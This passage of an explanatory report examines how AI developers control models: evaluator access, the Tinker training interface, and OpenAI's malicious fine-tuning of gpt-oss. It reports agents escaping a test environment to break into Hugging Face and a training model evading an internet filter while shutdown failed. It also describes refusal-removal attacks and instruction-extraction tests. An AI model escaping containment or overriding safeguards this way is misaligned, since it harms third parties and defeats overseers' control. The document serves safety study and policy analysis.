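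thezvi approves of the four organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised, because OpenAI decides what to share according to the needs of each evaluation. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI's narrower version is defensible. It follows the principle of least privilege, and nothing that happened that summer was a reason to relax that principle for evaluators. But an evaluator who can see only what a planned study requires is unlikely to find problems nobody anticipated, and those are the problems employee-level access would help with most.

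Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. These terms prevent OpenAI from secretly suppressing a finding, though readers may sometimes have to trust Apollo's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

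Much less is known about Anthropic's own pledge. According to a headline carried in NDTV Profit's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During An AI Security Test*, Anthropic will embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, but the headline doesn't establish what access the evaluators have or whether they have started.

### When the developer holds every control

Running the tests inside the company does not guarantee containment either. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI ran the models, the test and the network. Its agents found a previously unknown software flaw, left the sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said this was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according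 to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

OpenAI could have chosen other tools, limited the length of the runs, watched the traffic or stopped the models at any time. These controls didn't help while OpenAI didn't know about the hole in the environment.

OpenAI's monitoring was much better two months later. On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the shutdown had worked, the model would have been outside its limits for about a tenth as long.

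TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause in training to this escape. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports OpenAI's 23 October announcement that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. A 1 December report on the Russian site MirTesen covers the move to an isolated environment and the restart of training. It describes no new escape and is probably late news of the same events.

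### Training a model without holding its weights

The tests went wrong because of what the models could reach. Developers also worry that a researcher, or a researcher's AI agent, will copy the weights. An interface designed for outside customers can reduce this risk without stopping the research.

Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, lets users control the training method, unlike OpenAI's fine-tuning API. The model stays on Thinking Machines' servers. The user's program sends inputs and a formula for the loss. The server runs the model, calculates how the loss would change with each number in a small LoRA addition to the model, and adjusts the addition when the user's program sends the command.

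In the notation used earlier for LoRA, the model's original weights are $W$ and the addition is $BA$. In its simplest form, one training step is

$$A\leftarrow A-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A},\qquad B\leftarrow B-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The server needs $W$ to calculate the loss, but it never sends $W$ to the user. Because the user chooses $L$, the same interface can handle ordinary fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

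Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* argues that AI companies should have their own staff use an interface like Tinker. Its guess is that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading companies do so on machines that hold the weights. Any of them could copy the weights, or train or run the model without leaving a record, for example to practise ways of fooling it before it is used as a monitor. An interface would make theft much harder and could log every request. The argument applies equally to AI agents that do research, which are becoming more common inside these companies.

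The 90% figure is a guess, and Redwood discloses that it had early access to Tinker in return for reporting bugs. The argument doesn't depend much on either. Even if only half of the researchers currently work with the weights, each one who switches to an interface is one fewer person who could steal them.

Redwood Research thinks most research could be done this way, and that much of the rest can use small models or early versions that aren't dangerous. The main exception is the study of a model's internals, which evaluators like Goodfire do. A developer could return selected internal measurements through an interface, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for outside evaluators, but those measurements can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A company might also find an interface slower than direct access. And an interface doesn't prevent the kind of covert malicious fine-tuning that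 Halawi and colleagues demonstrated on GPT-4.

An interface of this kind also does nothing to limit a model's tools, so it wouldn't have prevented the summer's incidents.

According to Redwood's description of Tinker at its launch, users can download only the addition, $A$ and $B$, which is useless without $W$. That isn't much of an obstacle, because Tinker offers open-weight models and anyone can get $W$ elsewhere.

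For a closed model, the same download would be far less useful but not harmless, because the dimensions of $A$ and $B$ would reveal some of the model's structure. A developer could leave out the download function. Evaluators could still fine-tune with their own loss function, which Charnock and colleagues place at Level 3, and the trained copy would stay where the developer can log its use and delete it.

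## Published weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI deliberately gave up that kind of control over gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b by publishing their weights, which anyone can download, run offline and retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models for harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

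OpenAI couldn't correct a mistake after publishing the weights, so it first tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity through training. It used the results to help decide whether to publish.

### What changes after the download

The larger model is about 65 GB and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one is about 14 GB and needs a computer with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Once downloaded, either model works without a connection to OpenAI. A user can copy the model, alter it or post an altered version under a new name, and OpenAI may never find out.

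| Control | What OpenAI has left after the download |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | Nothing. Whoever runs the copy connects the tools |
| Run limits | Nothing. The copy can run for as long as its owner pays for electricity |
| Visibility of traffic | Nothing. Prompts and answers stay on the user's machine |
| Live filtering | Nothing. The user decides whether to install a filter |
| Customer selection | Licence terms, which anyone can accept |
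| Trained behaviour | Whatever OpenAI put into the weights before release, until someone trains it out |
| Withdrawal or update | OpenAI can publish a better version but can't recall the old one |

Most of these controls pass to whoever runs the copy. A hospital with gpt-oss on its own servers can choose the model's tools, keep logs and install a classifier, and OpenAI warns businesses that they may need to add such protections. These protections guard against misuse by the hospital's staff but not by the hospital itself, which can switch them off. Cloud companies that host gpt-oss have the same controls over their customers.

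These operators also get a model that is worse at following their rules than o4-mini, OpenAI's comparable closed model. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override an operator's instruction not to say "access granted". The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time and o4-mini 91.7%. When users tried to extract the operator's hidden instructions, the rates were 83.2% and 99.3%. The two models were about equally resistant to known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. An operator with the skill and money can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist better.

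*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts gpt-oss with GPT-4o. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times, but a recall would fail even if only a few people kept their copies.

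### What the licence can do

OpenAI published the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with a usage policy. Apache 2.0, a standard licence for free software, lets anyone use, change and sell copies as long as they keep certain notices, and the copyright permission it grants is irrevocable. Unlike the Responsible AI License, it doesn't ban harmful uses.

A stricter licence would have little effect on users OpenAI can't see. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The Apache 2.0 licence allows people to make and share versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards disabled.

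Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as more groups work on a model. One group may train it, a second may remove its refusals, and a third, in another country, may connect it to tools. Even if someone proves harm, each group can blame the others.

### Training gpt-oss for harm

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are limited evidence about a model that others can retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI instead tested a retrained version of gpt-oss, using an approach they call malicious fine-tuning.

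They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That last assumption depends more on skill than on money. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $6.3 million at an assumed $3 an hour, so the richest of these attackers could afford a run of that size.

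OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, using the same software it uses to train its own reasoning models. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while the model's score on a set of hard science questions stayed about the same. The training had removed the model's refusals, one of the few controls that remain after someone downloads the weights.

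#### Biology

For biology, OpenAI trained the model further on specialist material. It also trained the model to use a web browser, because browsing had improved earlier models' results. It compared the resulting model with a version of o3, its closed model, that didn't refuse requests. It also tested three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss and the experts | Trained gpt-oss and o3 | Trained gpt-oss and other open models |
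|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

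The expert scores are not all the same kind of baseline. The 80%, for example, is the score for the answers most experts chose, while a strong individual expert scored 63%. The model card, unlike the paper, ranks o3 first on practical knowledge. The paper used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before release, which may explain the difference.

SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

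Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Both are much easier than the rest of OpenAI's programme, so an attacker with a small fraction of the assumed budget could probably get most of that improvement.

#### Cybersecurity

OpenAI trained a second version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with common security programs and a browser that couldn't open pages containing the solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

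The training made little difference. On professional challenges, the model's improvement was within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that the model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Neither model solved any of five cyber ranges without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its performance, and the browser helped in only 4% of attempts.

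A persistent attacker can try again after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much retrying would help with a formula for the share of challenges solved within $k$ attempts:

$$S(k)=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ accounts for attempts that fail in the same way. If $p$ is 0.3 and the attempts are independent ($\alpha = 1$), four attempts solve about 76% of the challenges. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, reaching the same share takes 16 attempts.

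Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone can fail that many times while looking for flaws in a private copy of a program, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed in a company's network.

#### What could make the results too low

Wallace and colleagues accept that they may not have reached the true worst case. Their training data was small and incomplete, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

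Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work. A model that finds a mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure has a skill an attacker would need, but the test doesn't show whether a novice with the model's help could complete the whole task.

### The decision and the reviewers' doubts

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity even after extra training. OpenAI also judged that publishing the model would add little to what people could already do with open models. It had given only gpt-oss the extra training, so the other open models could probably be made more capable than their scores showed. This supports the claim that gpt-oss added little, but it also means nobody had measured how dangerous those other models could become.

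Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent. The three urgent ones it declined were:

- to use a stronger scaffold, which picks the best of several attempts, in every test
- to stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model is High
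- to estimate what an attacker could do by combining gpt-oss with closed models, using each where the other refuses or falls short

OpenAI declined the last one because closed models rarely refused its harmless test questions, so the experiment would have revealed little. That is a fair point about the tests, but it doesn't settle the reviewers' question, because a real attacker could ask a closed model for the harmless parts of a job and gpt-oss for the rest.

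METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. Its most serious concern was the threshold for High capability in biology. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't share them or its reasons for them. METR points out that o3 already beat the expert baselines in three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for rating o3 below High may therefore have depended on that one test, and much of the case for gpt-oss depended on its being weaker than o3.

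OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, since the company says it also considers threat models and available safeguards. But outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to the threshold.

METR's independence had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to a confidential draft. OpenAI also accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

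The tests did not cover attackers who build on someone else's retraining of gpt-oss. A biology company with more money than the attacker assumed in the tests might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result. A malicious person could then start from that version without paying for the company's work.

### How well the decision has aged

Time affects OpenAI's two main findings differently. The finding that gpt-oss added little to existing open models becomes more likely to hold as stronger open models appear and attackers have less reason to use gpt-oss. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss.

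The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is less secure. The weights haven't changed, but people can now give them better scaffolds, tools and training data. OpenAI can reconsider a hosted model when this happens, but it can't reverse the release of gpt-oss. Its worst-case estimate therefore had to cover future methods as well as those of August 2025.

The cyber results are the least reliable guide to later models. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Developers work hard to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers, and a newer open model that lacks these weaknesses might gain much more from the same cyber training.

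Comparing each release with the previous ones also has a flaw, which Wallace and colleagues recognise. If every new open model is only 3 points better than the best existing one, each developer can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, but after ten releases open models are 30 points better. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit, and OpenAI's unpublished thresholds matter most for that limit.

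That limit may have been close. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite estimates, made in 2024 and 2025, that the best open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap also held for biology, open models would have matched ChatGPT agent between January and July 2026.

It is uncertain how many developers of later open-weight models have tested them before release by training them to cause harm. Such a test is expensive, and a bad result would give the developer a reason not to release the model. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed better tests of modified models among the open technical problems. A developer that skips the test can compare its model with gpt-oss, but that comparison becomes a weaker measure of absolute danger as models improve.

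### Safeguards that survive retraining

OpenAI's estimate of the worst case would have mattered much less if the company could have made gpt-oss's safeguards hard to remove. Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive further training. Casper and colleagues don't expect it ever to be complete, since enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removing safeguards too expensive or too difficult for most attackers.

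Most methods try to suppress a harmful ability after the model has learned it. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activity and harmless ones do not. But these methods mostly leave the knowledge in the weights, and further training can quickly make it usable again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing methods consistently failed within a few hundred training steps.

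Researchers tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training data so that the models would never learn it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. An automatic filter removed documents related to biological threats, using less than 1% of the computing power that training took. The strictest version removed about 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless.

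For safety reasons, O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge related to biological threats rather than instructions for making them. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they used cleaned-up versions. On one of these, where the model couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

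O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models remained resistant through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtered models did best against nearly every attack that altered them or their internal activity.

Filtering also protects against users removing a safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models, because the text didn't contain it. If the furniture shop tuned a filtered model on its complaints, it wouldn't accidentally give the model expert knowledge of pathogens.

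#### How much resistance that is

The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at the same assumed rate of $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI imagined an attacker who could afford at least about 10,000 times as much computing, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop such an attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a large amount of training, and that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They argue that good data would be the bottleneck. The dataset they used and its accompanying test cost more than $200,000 to make, and data on truly dangerous methods should be harder to get. The argument is plausible for a lone attacker, but less so for a state with its own biologists.

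The models were also small, with about a seventeenth of gpt-oss-120b's parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues hadn't trained them to hold conversations or use tools. Larger models may learn more from the few relevant documents a filter misses.

OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which hadn't had the same cuts, and found that gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. The two results may not conflict, because if a fact appeared in 1,000 documents, halving the dataset still leaves about 500, which is plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter matter, but add that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them.

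Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge from a broad field of science. It works poorly against tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up from almost any text. Cybersecurity is also difficult to filter, since the knowledge needed to attack a system is closely related to the knowledge needed to defend it. Fine-tuning could still remove a filtered open model's refusals, and the model could then help with fraud.

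#### What a search tool changes

Even after filtering removes dangerous knowledge from a model, the model can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped because it interfered with the model's use of the passage. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and gave them the passages.

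This limits what filtering can do for a model like gpt-oss. OpenAI trained it to search the web and run code, and supplied sample software for both. When OpenAI hosts a model, it can block dangerous websites, as it did for ChatGPT agent. The user of a downloaded model chooses the search tool and what it can open, or can have the model search a private collection of papers.

O'Brien and colleagues answer that such a model adds little danger, because anyone who can give it a search tool could search for the same information herself. This answer works if the right page is easy to find, but less well if finding it requires searching a large technical literature, because ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at finding and combining such sources. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would search, since the researchers gave the models the right passage.

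The same finding could help developers that don't publish their weights. A developer could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then let only vetted biologists connect it to a database containing that knowledge. Choosing which tools a user gets would then limit the knowledge the model can access as well as the actions it can take, but only while the developer controls the tools.

### Is a fine-tuning API as risky as published weights?

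Some people argue that keeping a model's weights private makes little difference if customers can fine-tune the model, as they could through OpenAI's API. That is true of refusals, which attackers have removed cheaply both from models with published weights and through API fine-tuning.

| | Fine-tuning API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing refusals | At most $1.70 per model in the 2026 attacks on OpenAI's models | Under $200 for Llama 2 70B in an early attack |
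| Possible changes | Only the kinds of training the developer offers | Any |
| Records | The training file, the account and requests to the tuned model, if the developer keeps them | None that reach the developer |
| Revocation | The developer can delete the tuned model | Nobody can delete every copy |
| Lifetime | Until the developer retires the model | As long as someone keeps a copy |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public. The cost figures don't support this. They come from different years and models, so they can't show that removing safeguards through the API is generally cheaper, but making removal more expensive isn't the main advantage of keeping the weights private.

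Toh and Jain also argue, more convincingly, that a provider can detect and revoke an attack through an API, while nobody can do either with published weights. Detection is less certain than they suggest, since OpenAI's checks have missed several attacks. But when researchers report a way to remove refusals, OpenAI can still change its screening and delete the affected models. A similar report about gpt-oss would help OpenAI only with its next model.

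Revoking API access to a tuned model matters a lot if an attacker still needs the model's help, but it achieves nothing once the model has given them a complete set of dangerous instructions. In that second case, the API is about as risky as published weights. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can't lose access, has unlimited time to improve their copy, and can share each improvement.

### The case for publishing anyway

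Published weights are permanent, which makes them risky but is also one of their main attractions. A business that runs gpt-oss doesn't have to worry about a retirement date, a change in its supplier's data policy or a dispute between its supplier and its owner. A government order to suspend access wouldn't switch off its copy. Hospitals that run it can keep patients' records on their own machines, and OpenAI suggests this could help in global health, where privacy and cost are often obstacles. On a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3.

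Published weights also help researchers. Much of what they know about how fine-tuning weakens refusals comes from models whose weights they could inspect, and Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that made independent safety research possible. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's chain of thought to look acceptable, partly so that outsiders could study whether monitoring a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

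Publishing weights also means a few companies no longer decide who may use a model, and people can adapt models to languages and needs that those companies neglect.

Toh and Jain list Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face among the supporters of open weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic among those who prefer to keep frontier models closed. The division isn't strict, since OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Toh and Jain also note that a US government agency, the NTIA, concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act if models became more dangerous.

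The opponents mostly accept these benefits for weaker models. They object that the worst outcome gets worse as models improve, while the developer remains unable to respond after release. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Toh and Jain propose that regulators sort models into three groups. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Models for research and development would be open or restricted depending on their capability. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and they wouldn't receive the weights. Toh and Jain belong to a foundation that promotes this approach, and admit that it wouldn't prevent all misuse. It would also need cooperation between countries, because a model published in one country is available in all of them.

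The scheme is hard to apply to gpt-oss. By capability, gpt-oss probably belonged in the middle group in 2025, so publishing its weights could have been acceptable. But Toh and Jain would also restrict a model, or move it up a group, if its safeguards don't survive hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI had shown that gpt-oss's refusals don't survive it, and almost no other open model's would either, so a strict regulator would end up restricting nearly all of the middle group. A more workable rule would be based on what a model can do once its safeguards are gone, which OpenAI tried to measure.
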